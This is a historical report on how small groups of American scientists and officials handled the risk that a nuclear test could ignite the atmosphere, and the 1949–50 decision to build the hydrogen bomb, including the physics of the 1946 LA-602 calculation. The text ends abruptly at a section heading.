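# Atmospheric ignition and the hydrogen bomb as precedents for decisions by small groups about human survival

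## How a few people came to decide about nuclear weapons in secret

Twice between 1942 and 1950, small groups of American scientists and officials made decisions in secret about the survival of humanity. The first group worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and had to ask whether a test could accidentally set off a reaction that would spread through the air and destroy the world. The physicists concluded that it could not, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. The second group advised President Harry Truman on whether the United States should build the hydrogen bomb, a weapon with no upper limit to its power. In January 1950, Truman ordered work on it to proceed, against the advice of the government's leading scientific advisers.

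Calculation could in principle show whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but it could not settle whether to build the hydrogen bomb. Yet both questions were left to a handful of people with security clearances, which is one reason students of later technologies return to them. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), the philosopher Toby Ord offers the bomb project as a case study for people developing artificial intelligence or synthetic biology. He warns them not to use it as a map, since they are not working on the brink of total war and their technologies are not weapons.

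### Fission, fusion and yield

An atom has a small, dense nucleus made of protons, which carry a positive electric charge, and neutrons, which carry none. In fission, a heavy nucleus splits. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, a form that makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium, the nucleus breaks into two roughly equal pieces. The products weigh slightly less than the original because some of the mass has turned into energy. Fission also releases neutrons, usually two, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the US Energy Department's official history. Those neutrons can split more nuclei and start a chain reaction.

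One fission releases very little energy, so a bomb needs a huge number of them very quickly. If each fission sets off two more, the number doubles at every step, and about eighty doublings reach the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium, roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴. Above a certain quantity, the critical mass, the metal starts a chain reaction on its own. A designer therefore has to keep the material apart, or spread out, until the moment of firing, which puts a practical limit on how much a fission bomb can hold.

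Fusion is the joining of light nuclei. Two nuclei of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, release energy when they merge, but their positive charges push them apart, and only at temperatures of many millions of degrees do enough of them collide hard enough to join. Stars reach such temperatures, but nothing on Earth did so on any scale until the first fission bomb in 1945. Deuterium has no critical mass, so any amount of it stays inert until something heats it. If a fission explosion could ignite one end of a store of deuterium and the reaction then sustained itself, a bigger bomb would need only more fuel. Physicists in the 1940s called the proposed hydrogen bomb based on this idea "the Super". The same idea led to the fear that a bomb could ignite the air or the oceans, because air and seawater also contain light nuclei.

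The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, expressed as the weight of the chemical explosive TNT that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT and a megaton is a million. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the Manhattan Project, estimated in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the first bombs would yield 5 to 20 kilotons and that later ones might reach 100. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. Nine years later, the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo yielded about 15 megatons, a thousand times as much as the Hiroshima bomb and 150 times Groves's estimate for later bombs.

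### Who held authority during the war

On 9 October 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt gave Vannevar Bush, the engineer who headed the government's wartime science agency, permission to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but Bush was to come back to him before going on to production. From then on, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, broad policy belonged mainly to a Top Policy Group of five people: Bush, his deputy James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army's chief of staff, George Marshall. Roosevelt approved Bush's next report on 19 January 1942 in a one-line note advising Bush to keep the document in his own safe.

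Seven people directed the work from day to day. Smyth calls them "a small group" in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's published account. One of them, the physicist Arthur Compton, ran the research on chain reactions and weapon theory, so he supervised the theorists whom J. Robert Oppenheimer gathered at Berkeley in the summer of 1942. When those theorists came upon the possibility of igniting the atmosphere, Oppenheimer reported it to Compton.

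In September 1942 the Army put Groves in command of the whole project, under a Military Policy Committee whose members came from the Army, the Navy and Bush's agency. Oppenheimer became director of the weapons laboratory that opened at Los Alamos, New Mexico, the following spring. Groves controlled the project so closely that nobody could travel between sites without his permission, as the Nuclear Museum notes.

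It is harder to establish how closely Roosevelt supervised any of this. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, Groves said he did not know whether the President had ever inquired, and that Bush had kept him posted. Groves probably made Roosevelt sound more remote than he was, since Bush wrote in June 1943 that Roosevelt had asked him about the timetable and German progress. But Roosevelt's regular informants were the men who ran the project, and he had no separate group of experts to tell him if they were wrong.

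Compton chose the site of the first nuclear reactor without informing Groves or the committee that oversaw the scientific work. In the autumn of 1942 his laboratory was building the reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium, in a racket court under the stands of a football field in the crowded city of Chicago. Gosling recounts that when the committee found out in November, Groves and a group of scientists that included Oppenheimer spent several days satisfying themselves that the reaction would not run out of control. They were right, and on 2 December the pile sustained a chain reaction at a power of half a watt. The reviewers were all colleagues of Compton, and the people of Chicago had no say.

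### Civilian control after 1946

The U.S. Congress replaced these wartime arrangements with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which took the programme away from the Army and divided authority over it as follows.

| Who | Composition | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| President | One person | Consents to the production of weapons, at least once a year; sets the yearly output of fissionable material |
| Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) | Five civilians whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms | Owns all fissionable material; runs research, production and weapons development |
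| General Advisory Committee (GAC) | Nine civilians whom the President appoints | Advises the AEC on scientific and technical matters |
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy | Nine senators and nine representatives | Handles all atomic energy bills; has a right to full and current information from the AEC |

The GAC could not issue orders. Its influence came from its members, who included Oppenheimer, its chair, and several of the country's other most eminent physicists. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, wrote in The New York Review of Books that the committee's advice on technical questions had almost always been decisive. Its advice against the hydrogen bomb in October 1949 was the great exception. The Act allowed the AEC to carry out weapons research on its own authority, but required the President's express consent for it to make weapons. The President also had the final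 say in disputes between the AEC and the armed services, so the decision about a new class of weapon was likely to be his.

The Joint Committee was powerful, but it was not a neutral outside check in 1949. Its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, was one of the most active advocates of the hydrogen bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 study of whether to copy the committee for intelligence oversight, reports that scholars rank it among the most powerful committees in the history of Congress. Part of that power came from access to secret data that other committees could not see, which left 513 of the 531 members of Congress dependent on the 18 who sat on the committee.

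### Who could know, and who could object

Nuclear secrecy began with scientists. In March 1939 Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi, three émigré physicists in New York, met to decide whether to publish the evidence that a chain reaction was possible. Szilard and Teller opposed publication because they feared that Germany would use the evidence. Fermi favored publication but, according to Ord, agreed to abide by the majority. A French team published anyway. By June 1940, eighteen months before the United States entered the war, a committee of American scientists was screening papers on fission before publication.

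Bush's organisation then adopted compartmentalization, the rule that people receive only the classified information their task requires. Quist argues in *Security Classification of Information* that the civilian scientists in charge were the first to impose the rule, and that they did so to convince the armed services that academics could keep a secret. Groves enforced it with a severity that many of the scientists came to resent. About half a million people worked on the Manhattan Project in total, and many learned what they had been making when they heard the radio news on the day Hiroshima was bombed. Only seven or eight members of Congress knew about the project, according to the Statecraft interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*. Roosevelt never told Truman, his last vice president, about it.

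Gosling calls this secrecy a blessing in disguise because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary peacetime politics. Speed mattered to people who believed they were racing Germany, but the same freedom meant that nobody could object on behalf of those outside the project. Compartmentalization could also endanger those inside it. Quist mentions an allegation that it almost led to an accidental chain reaction at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Los Alamos was a partial exception, because Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia where its senior scientists could question one another.

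After the war, Congress made the secrecy rules more permanent. The wartime project had used the general classification system that Roosevelt established by executive order in March 1940, and the Energy Department's Office of Nuclear and National Security Information dates the separate nuclear system to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" along with the production of fissionable material and its use for power. Such information is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if no official has marked it secret and that person has no connection with the government. Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States could bring the death penalty, and disclosing it with "reason to believe" that it would help a foreign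 nation could bring ten years in prison. In the same section of the Act, Congress declared that a free exchange of ideas and criticisms was essential to scientific progress.

Habit kept the decisions secret as much as law did. In 1949 George Kennan, head of the State Department's policy planning staff, was the Secretary of State's senior adviser on hydrogen bomb policy. He did not know how many fission bombs the United States had or would soon have, or how powerful they were, and Bundy adds that he never asked. The participants accepted Truman's view that even the existence of the question of whether to build the hydrogen bomb was a secret. There was a case for protecting technical details, including the fact that nobody in the United States yet knew how to make such a bomb work, but the case for hiding the question itself was much weaker. Soviet scientists already knew that hydrogen bombs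 might be possible, from their own work, from the spy Klaus Fuchs and from stray American remarks, so the secrecy mostly kept American citizens out of the argument.

### Timeline, 1942 to 1954

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Summer 1942 | Oppenheimer's group at Berkeley discusses fusion bombs; Teller raises the possibility of atmospheric ignition |
| 17 September 1942 | The Army appoints Groves to command the Manhattan Project |
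| 28 December 1942 | Roosevelt approves full-scale plants for bomb material |
| 16 July 1945 | Trinity, the first nuclear test, in New Mexico |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima |
| 1 August 1946 | The Atomic Energy Act becomes law |
| 23 September 1949 | Truman announces that the Soviet Union has exploded an atomic device |
| End of October 1949 | The GAC advises against developing the Super |
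| 19 November 1949 | Truman asks three officials, the Special Committee, to advise him |
| 31 January 1950 | Truman announces that work on the hydrogen bomb will continue |
| 1 November 1952 | The United States sets off the first explosion of several megatons |
| August 1953 | First Soviet thermonuclear test |
| March 1954 | Castle Bravo explodes with three times its predicted yield |

### What makes a decision of this kind

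In this report, a small-group existential decision is a choice that few people make, that could affect everyone's survival, and whose reasoning nobody outside the group examines beforehand. A decision can have one of these features and lack another, so the ignition question, the hydrogen bomb and the AI decisions of 2026 each need to be tested against all three. For example, Compton's choice of a site in Chicago involved few people and no outside scrutiny, but a runaway pile would have harmed only the city.

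The first feature concerns the people who had the power to stop the act, not everyone who worked on it. The Manhattan Project employed some 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, but almost none of them could have called off a test or knew that there would be one.

A decision has stakes for everyone only if it carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A fire through the whole atmosphere would be such a catastrophe. The hydrogen bomb poses an existential risk less directly, because building one kills nobody and the danger depends on later choices about arsenals and war. Ord describes extinction through a nuclear winter as no more than a real possibility, even after an all-out nuclear war.

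Outside scrutiny means a check, before the act, by people who do not belong to the project and have no stake in whether it goes ahead. Ord finds none in the ignition case. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, so those calculations got less outside scrutiny than an ordinary academic paper does. The scientists also had reason to hope for a reassuring answer, because they wanted the bomb for their country. The 1949 debate is harder to classify. The members of the GAC were part-time civilian advisers who were free to say no, and did. But they were also insiders with clearances, several of whom had helped build the first atomic bombs, and they accepted an instruction to keep their advice secret.

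## The fear of igniting the atmosphere, from Berkeley in 1942 to the Trinity test

Most of what people know about the ignition question comes from the recollections of the physicists who argued over it, several of whom told the story only decades later. Few of their wartime papers on the subject have come to light. They agree that Teller raised the danger and Hans Bethe argued it away, but disagree about how long the worry lasted and how far it spread. The best-known detail, a rule that work would stop if the chance of catastrophe exceeded three in a million, comes from a single 1959 magazine article.

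### Teller's question at Berkeley

In July 1942 Oppenheimer brought a small group of theoretical physicists to the University of California, Berkeley, to judge whether an atomic bomb was feasible. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) lists eight participants besides Oppenheimer, including Teller, Emil Konopinski, Robert Serber and Bethe. Serber had been working on the theory of the fission bomb since the spring, and Bethe had worked out before the war which fusion reactions power the stars.

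The participants spent little of the meeting on fission. The remaining uncertainties seemed to concern the size of the bomb and hardly at all whether it would work. Serber recalled in *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992) that everyone treated the matter as settled and wanted to talk about something interesting. Teller turned the discussion to fusion. Fermi had suggested to him some months earlier that a fission explosion might set it off in deuterium. Every morning Teller came in with a new idea for a hydrogen bomb, and overnight Bethe would find what was wrong with it.

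One of Teller's mistakes also matters for the question of igniting the air. He had calculated how much energy the fusing deuterium would release and how hot it would get, but he had forgotten about radiation. A very hot gas fills with light. Doubling the temperature doubles the energy of the moving particles but multiplies the energy of the light by sixteen, because that energy rises with the fourth power of the temperature. Beyond a certain point, almost all the added heat goes into radiation and the gas stops getting hotter. Bethe then thought of a process that drains the energy even faster, in which fast electrons strike particles of light and pass energy to them. The group called it the inverse Compton effect, after Arthur Compton, who supervised their work. Serber thought Teller's calculations never worked after these corrections.

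Teller's worry about the atmosphere grew out of his plan for the Super, because heat that could ignite deuterium might also ignite the nitrogen that makes up most of the air. In a 1991 interview, whose transcript Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015), Bethe recalled Teller pointing out that two nitrogen nuclei could collide and become oxygen and carbon, releasing a lot of energy. Teller asked whether this could happen in the air, and Bethe said the question "caused great excitement". According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), the group also considered a reaction between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour.

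Bethe did the calculation and found it "just incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei would get close enough to react. A nitrogen nucleus has seven protons and a deuterium nucleus has one, so two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly as two deuterium nuclei at the same distance. He also found unjustified assumptions in Teller's estimate, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

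Historians describe those assumptions differently. Galison and Bernstein write in *In Any Light* (1989) that Teller's first equations used only the roughest approximations, which made the Super look so easy to ignite that it might set off the light elements in the Earth's crust too. Ord calls the assumptions very conservative, which would mean that Teller assumed the more dangerous case wherever he was unsure. If so, his approach was appropriate for a first look at a possible catastrophe, and Bethe's correction was the natural next step.

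Serber recalled that atmospheric ignition was an open question for only a few hours. John Lestone, a scientist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, says Bethe took one hour to dismiss the idea as "rubbish". These accounts come from people who thought the idea silly, or from their successors, and probably make the episode seem more clear-cut than it was. Nobody in 1942 had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so, as Wiescher and Langanke point out, Bethe could estimate that ignition was very improbable but could not strictly exclude it.

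### Oppenheimer's visit to Compton

Oppenheimer seems to have left before Bethe had finished. Bethe remembered him calling ignition "a terrible possibility" and going off to tell Compton. Compton was on holiday at Otsego Lake in Michigan. Oppenheimer telephoned ahead and took a train across much of the country. Compton met him at the station and drove him to the lake, where they could talk in secret.

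Serber mentioned only a telephone conversation, and thought Oppenheimer had made a "big mistake" by raising the subject with Compton, who "didn't have enough sense to shut up about it". Bethe said in 1982 that in Oppenheimer's place he would not have bothered to go. Both were judging Oppenheimer's decision by what they later knew. At the time, Oppenheimer led a group that had just thought of a way its work might kill everyone, and the only evidence against this was one colleague's quick estimate. It's hard to see what else a responsible person would have done.

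The trip took place in the summer of 1942. Nautilus gives July 1943 and has Oppenheimer travelling from Los Alamos, but nearly everything else about the episode contradicts that:

- Bethe dated it to 1942 and remembered Oppenheimer coming back to the Berkeley group afterwards.
- Compton was Oppenheimer's superior in the summer of 1942. A year later Oppenheimer was running Los Alamos under Groves.
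- Oppenheimer had summarised the group's ideas about fusion in a memorandum of 20 August 1942, so the possibility of a fusion bomb would have been old news by July 1943.
- Teller, in *Making sure that an even greater explosion would not be set off*, a recollection he recorded in 1996, said that Compton treated the danger as one of the main arguments for giving the bomb designers a separate laboratory. That laboratory opened in the spring of 1943.

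Accounts differ on what the two men decided at the lake. Wiescher and Langanke, summarizing Compton's memoir *Atomic Quest* (1956), write that he and Oppenheimer concluded they needed further experiments to confirm that the air would not sustain a runaway reaction. According to *Nautilus*, they decided they had to press ahead while they tried to work out the risk, in case the Germans got a bomb first.

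The second version is hard to reconcile with the most famous lines of the memoir, which Ord quotes. Compton called an explosion of the air or the ocean "the ultimate catastrophe" and wrote that even enslavement by the Nazis would be preferable to any chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind". If he believed that, he had the option of risking a Nazi victory instead. He probably held this view well before the 1950s. In September 1945, when he and three colleagues were advising against the Super, he wrote to Henry Wallace that they "should prefer defeat in war" to a victory won through the human disaster such a weapon would cause.

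But accepting defeat would not have removed the danger. If Teller had been right, Ord notes, a secret German programme could have set off the disaster as easily as the American one. The Americans therefore had reason to do the calculation whether or not they built a bomb, and a finding that the air could burn would have been of limited use unless the Germans learned of it too.

### Three chances in a million

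The supposed threshold first appeared in print in 1959, when *The American Weekly*, a Sunday supplement, published the novelist Pearl Buck's interview with Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. By Buck's account, Compton said he would not proceed with the project if calculation proved that the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in one million. Calculation then "proved the figures slightly less", and the project went on.

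Buck put both the limit and the result in her own words, although she quoted Compton directly elsewhere in the article. Many of those quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, as Nautilus observes. In the memoir Compton wrote "This would be the ultimate catastrophe", and in Buck's article he says "It would be the ultimate catastrophe". Compton may have retold the story in the words he had once written, but Buck may also have worked partly from the book, in which case it is unclear how much of the conversation took place as she reported it. The number does not appear in the lines of the memoir that Ord quotes or in Wiescher and Langanke's summary of what the two men concluded.

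It's also unclear who could have calculated such a figure. Bethe told Horgan that Compton never saw his calculations or Konopinski's much better later ones. The calculations that have come to light compare how fast heated air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy, which gives a ratio rather than a probability. To turn that ratio into odds, someone would have had to judge how likely the calculation was to be wrong, and none of the participants described doing so. It would also have been quite a coincidence for the result to fall just under the limit.

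The number has changed as people have repeated it.

| Year | Who | The odds of ignition |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Buck, reporting Compton | A limit of about three in a million, and a result "slightly less" |
| 1975 | Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, citing Buck | Slightly less than three in a million |
| 1976 | Bethe, replying to Dudley | None, because ignition is impossible |
| 1996 | Teller | An assurance of "one in a million" at first, "one in many trillions" after later work |
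| 2015 | Horgan, summarising Buck | Slightly less than one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure |

Bethe said, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," and added that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Bethe knew the calculations well enough to say with authority that the physicists had not computed a chance of three in a million. But Buck had interviewed Compton, not Bethe, and Bethe misdated the interview to 1947 or 1948, so he is not a reliable source for what Compton told Buck.

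Teller, who had worked on the same problem, was willing to give a number for the chance of ignition. He may have been using a figure of speech or half-remembering Buck, but more likely he and Bethe were talking about different things. Bethe was right that chance plays no part in whether air can sustain a fusion reaction. Teller was probably describing how sure the physicists were of the answer, as an engineer can be more or less sure that a bridge will hold a given lorry.

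Compton may well have mentioned three in a million to Buck, perhaps as a way of saying "as good as zero". There is no good evidence that the Manhattan Project applied the figure as a rule, although writers on later technologies, including AI, have borrowed it as one. Compton could not have applied it to the first test either. In Horgan's summary he approved "the atomic test", but by 1945 Groves and Oppenheimer's laboratory were in charge of the test. At most, such a rule could have guided Compton in 1942, when the bomb theorists worked under him.

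### What was on paper, and who knew

Serber recalled that after Oppenheimer spoke to Compton, the question of atmospheric ignition "somehow got into a document that went to Washington". Every so often after that, he said, someone there would notice it and send the question back to the physicists. He did not name the document or its readers.

At Los Alamos, Teller returned to the problem with Konopinski, in a group of not much more than half a dozen. He described their estimates as very thorough. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report on the subject in 1943, but only references to it have surfaced. The publicly available calculation, LA-602, dates from August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity. It probably follows the wartime reasoning, since two of its three authors had done the wartime work. But the evidence that the physicists had a sound argument before the test comes mostly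 from their own later statements.

Bethe, Teller and Konopinski had first discussed the danger at Berkeley, and they were also the people who checked it. Teller raised the alarm and came to accept that it was false, which counts in favour of the result. But he also badly wanted to build the Super, and a finding that fusion could spread through the air would have ended that project. Bethe was a superb critic, but at Berkeley he was attacking the case for danger, and nobody was assigned to attack the case for safety. Ord suggests two precautions that would have been possible even under wartime secrecy: a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, and a second group of physicists working on the problem separately.

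James Conant, Bush's civilian deputy, had heard of atmospheric ignition before the Trinity bomb went off, as his notes on the test show. The document Serber remembered may well have gone to Conant or someone near him, because Bush's agency still oversaw the research in the summer of 1942. Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, therefore made too strong a claim, if taken literally, when he argued in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that there is no evidence the scientists ever took the question to civilian authorities.

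If "civilian authorities" means the people who could overrule the project, Ellsberg's claim is better supported. None of these accounts describes anyone telling Stimson, Roosevelt or Truman about the risk of ignition, although there were opportunities to do so. On 30 September 1944, Bush and Conant wrote to Stimson about the future of atomic weapons, hoping that the prospect of a hydrogen bomb would persuade him and Roosevelt to consider international control. On 31 May 1945, a little over six weeks before Trinity, the Super came up again at a meeting of the Interim Committee, which advised Stimson on postwar atomic policy. Oppenheimer estimated that such a bomb might explode with the force of 10 to 100 million tons of TNT. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, attended. Galison and Bernstein describe both exchanges without mentioning ignition. They were writing about the politics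 of the Super, so the omission proves little, but it is what we would expect if the scientists considered the matter closed.

Their advice in June supports the same conclusion. The Interim Committee's scientific panel consisted of Oppenheimer, Compton, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence. In the middle of the month it recommended research on fusion explosions, which it thought could multiply the energy of the planned fission bombs by a thousand or more. Bethe believed that Compton never stopped worrying about the atmosphere. If so, it's odd that a panel including Compton gave this advice. He may have heard enough by then to reassure him, even without seeing the calculations.

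It is less certain whether Groves knew before the test. In the film *Oppenheimer* (2023), Groves hears that the chances of destroying the world are near zero and replies that zero would be nice. Los Alamos National Laboratory says that a version of this conversation really happened, but it then describes the exchange between Teller and Bethe. Groves did know about the question by March 1946, because the laboratory's director had forwarded him a letter from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who worried that an underwater test might ignite the sea.

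### Bets and a white flash

No account describes a formal finding, before the Trinity test, that it would not ignite the atmosphere. The people in charge were also under pressure in July 1945 because Truman was about to negotiate with Stalin at Potsdam, and his officials wanted him to know whether he had a working bomb.

While waiting in the desert for the Trinity test, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the explosion would set the atmosphere on fire. In some versions of the story, he also took bets on whether it would then destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Bethe told Horgan that Fermi did not believe in the danger and wanted to relieve the tension, and that perhaps a few people accepted.

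The bomb exploded at 5:30 in the morning on 16 July 1945, with the force of 18,600 tons of TNT. The physicist Isidor Rabi, watching from about ten miles away, said the flash lasted about two seconds and seemed to go on forever. Conant had expected a quick flash. When the white light filled the sky and stayed there, he believed for an instant that the atmosphere had caught fire. He knew the physicists had once discussed the possibility, and people at the site had joked about it minutes before.

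Conant's notes are better evidence than most on this subject because he wrote them as a witness to the test, not from memory in old age. They confirm that the joking took place and show that one of the project's most senior officials briefly believed the atmosphere had ignited. Conant was a chemist and had to rely on the physicists' assurance that the air would not burn. Bethe, who had done the calculation himself, said that ignition never occurred to him at the test. He was thinking about the initiator, the small device at the centre of the bomb that released the first neutrons, which he had helped to design and feared would fail.

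### Teller's letter of October 1945

Teller gave his own view of the Trinity risk three months later, in a letter to Fermi dated 31 October 1945. Fermi was a member of the scientific panel, which had by then turned against the Super, and Teller wrote to argue for it. He thought the United States could build a hydrogen bomb in five years and should do so, and he called the moral objection a fallacy. He also wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of the Super igniting the atmosphere, since its energy would be no more concentrated than an atomic bomb's. In his opinion the risks had been greater at the first atomic test, because the physicists' conclusions had then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts".

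Teller was trying to win support for the Super. He risked nothing by admitting some doubt about a test that had ended safely, and the admission made his confidence about the Super sound more considered. His argument was also incomplete, because a Super would heat far more air than a fission bomb even if its energy were no more concentrated. LA-602 had to address this point the following year.

Still, it is the nearest thing to a contemporary statement by someone who had done the calculations, and it does not fit well with Bethe's later insistence that everything was absolutely clear before the test. Teller meant that in July 1945 the physicists had been reasoning about temperatures nobody had ever produced on Earth, and that by October they had evidence from three explosions. He was not saying that the world had nearly ended. At least as Teller saw it, the calculations seem to have been correct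 but to have left the physicists at Trinity less certain than they would have liked.

### Heisenberg, Speer and Hitler

A version of the same fear reached the top of the German government. In 1942 physicists led by Werner Heisenberg presented the possibility of a uranium bomb to the German High Command. Albert Speer, the minister of armaments, wrote in his memoir, *Inside the Third Reich*, that he had asked Heisenberg whether a successful fission reaction could "be kept under control with absolute certainty" or might continue as a chain reaction. Heisenberg gave him no final answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the possibility that "the earth under his rule might be transformed into a glowing star". Hitler also joked that the scientists might one day set the globe on fire, though he was sure he would not live to see it.

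The Germans' fear about fission had less basis than Teller's about fusion, because a fission chain reaction would die out where the bomb's uranium or plutonium ended. Speer had also asked for absolute certainty, which a careful physicist may hesitate to give about anything. Nothing in Speer's account suggests that Heisenberg's group worked through the problem as Bethe did. Yet if Speer remembered correctly, Hitler heard that an atomic experiment might destroy the planet, and there is no record that anyone told Roosevelt or Truman the same.

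According to Speer, Hitler turned down the bomb because he already saw "not much profit in the matter", and what Speer reported from the physicists confirmed that view, though a reader of Speer might suppose Hitler did it to save the Earth. The physicists doubted they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war, according to Nautilus, and the money and effort went into the V-2 rocket instead.

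The Germans also made a technical error. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a material to slow its neutrons, and graphite, which Fermi used in Chicago, was the practical choice. The Germans tested graphite, got the measurement wrong and rejected it. They turned to heavy water, which they could get from only one source, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged that source. Ord writes that the Germans never discovered their mistake with the graphite.

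## The calculation that air cannot sustain a fusion reaction

Konopinski, Teller and a Los Alamos colleague, Cloyd Marvin, set out the case against ignition in LA-602, dated 14 August 1946, a year after Trinity. They assumed that something had already heated a region of air to an enormous temperature, then compared the energy that fusion adds to the region with the energy that radiation carries away. If fusion adds more than radiation removes, the region heats the air around it and the reaction spreads. Otherwise, the reaction dies out. They concluded that, at every temperature, radiation removes more energy than fusion adds.

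### Assuming the worst

Physicists measure the energy of a nuclear particle in millions of electronvolts, or MeV. They can also use MeV for temperature, because temperature reflects the average energy of the particles in a gas. A temperature of 1 MeV is about 11.6 billion degrees, while the centre of the Sun is at little more than a thousandth of an MeV.

The likelihood of a nuclear reaction depends on its cross section, the size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. The unit is the barn, 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. In 1946 no one had yet measured the cross section for two nitrogen nuclei. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller dealt with this and other gaps by "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable".

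The calculation used a cross section of 2 barns, roughly the area over which two nitrogen nuclei would touch, and counted every such contact as a reaction. The real size of the nuclei is a fair upper limit because a nitrogen nucleus with several MeV of energy has a wavelength much smaller than itself. A slow neutron, by contrast, behaves like a spread-out wave, so it can react with some nuclei as if they were hundreds of times their real size.

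They also assumed that each reaction would release 17.7 MeV, the yield when two nitrogen nuclei turn into magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). Most of the other possible outcomes release less. The formation of silicon releases more, but it is rare and its energy comes out as gamma rays, which would leave the hot region without heating it.

### What the air gains

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
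|---|---|---|
| Energy per reaction | 17.7 MeV | The alpha-particle reaction, assumed to happen every time |
| Cross section | 2 barns | The size of the nuclei; no measurement existed |
| Nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre | 4 × 10¹⁹ | Ordinary air that has had no time to expand |
| Average speed of one nucleus relative to another at 1 MeV | 5.9 × 10⁸ cm per second | The mass of nitrogen and the temperature |

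Multiplying the last three numbers gives the rate at which one nucleus reacts with others, about 47,000 times a second at 1 MeV. (No nucleus would last that long, of course. The figure is a rate, like a car's speed in kilometres per hour on a one-minute trip.) Each reaction uses two nuclei, so each nucleus should be credited with half of the 17.7 MeV. The result is about 420,000 MeV per second. Since speed rises with the square root of temperature, the general formula is

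energy gain per nucleus = 0.42 × 10⁶ × √T MeV per second,

where T is the temperature in MeV. At 10 MeV the gain is about 1.3 million MeV per second.

This formula treats slow collisions as being as dangerous as fast ones. But two nitrogen nuclei need between 8 and 9 MeV to overcome their mutual repulsion. Slower nuclei can still get through this barrier by quantum tunnelling, but the chance falls very steeply as the energy drops. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore repeated the calculation with the physicist George Gamow's tunnelling formula. Wiescher and Langanke explain that this calculation used a method Gamow and Teller had published in 1938 to work out how fast stars burn.

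The two versions agree at very high temperatures, where most collisions clear the barrier, but differ greatly at the temperatures bombs produce. Wiescher and Langanke say that a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees. At that temperature, Gamow's formula gives a rate of nitrogen fusion that is lower than the simple formula's by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰. That is why Bethe could dismiss the idea so quickly at Berkeley. LA-602 is a longer argument because it tries to show that the air would be safe even if it were tens of thousands of times hotter.

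Hydrogen was another possible fuel. An explosion over the sea could throw up steam, and the hydrogen in it might react with nitrogen. Only two of these reactions released enough energy to matter, and one of them needs nitrogen-15, which makes up less than half a percent of natural nitrogen. The hydrogen nucleus is also a smaller target than the nitrogen nucleus, with a cross section of 1 barn at most. Teller recalled for Web of Stories that he was more worried about neutrons, because nitrogen collisions could produce them and they might spread the reaction. The physicists had measurements showing that nitrogen's cross section for neutrons of around 1 MeV reached only about an eighth of a barn, even at its peaks.

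### What the air loses

At these temperatures every nitrogen nucleus has lost its seven electrons, and these free electrons emit nearly all the radiation. When a fast electron passes a nucleus, the electric attraction bends its path and the electron gives off X-rays. Physicists call this bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Air is so transparent to energetic X-rays that they carry energy out of the hot region.

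The electrons can radiate only the energy they receive, and they receive it slowly. Nuclei transfer energy easily to other nuclei of similar mass but poorly to electrons, which are thousands of times lighter, much as a bowling ball loses little speed when it hits a ping-pong ball. The electrons therefore stay much cooler than the nuclei. Their temperature settles where they radiate energy as fast as the nuclei supply it, which is roughly half an MeV when the nuclei are at 10 MeV. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller again made the more dangerous assumption, that all the energy from fusion went to the nuclei first.

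The estimate of the losses was more reliable than the estimate of the gains, because physicists understood how electrons radiate much better than how nitrogen nuclei fuse. In *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, Wiescher describes secret wartime experiments on this radiation with an 8-million-volt accelerator at the University of Notre Dame, which he believes confirmed the losses that LA-602 later used.

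Trapping the radiation would not help the reaction. The Trinity fireball did hold its heat in, since, as Wiescher and Langanke point out, it was opaque 16 milliseconds after the explosion. But at high temperatures, filling a volume with light takes far more energy than the nitrogen in it could provide, the same effect that had undone Teller's first calculations for the Super. If all the nitrogen in a sealed volume of air burned and no light escaped, the temperature would end up at around 16 million degrees, which is about as hot as the centre of the Sun but far too cool for nitrogen to fuse.

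### The safety factor of 1.6

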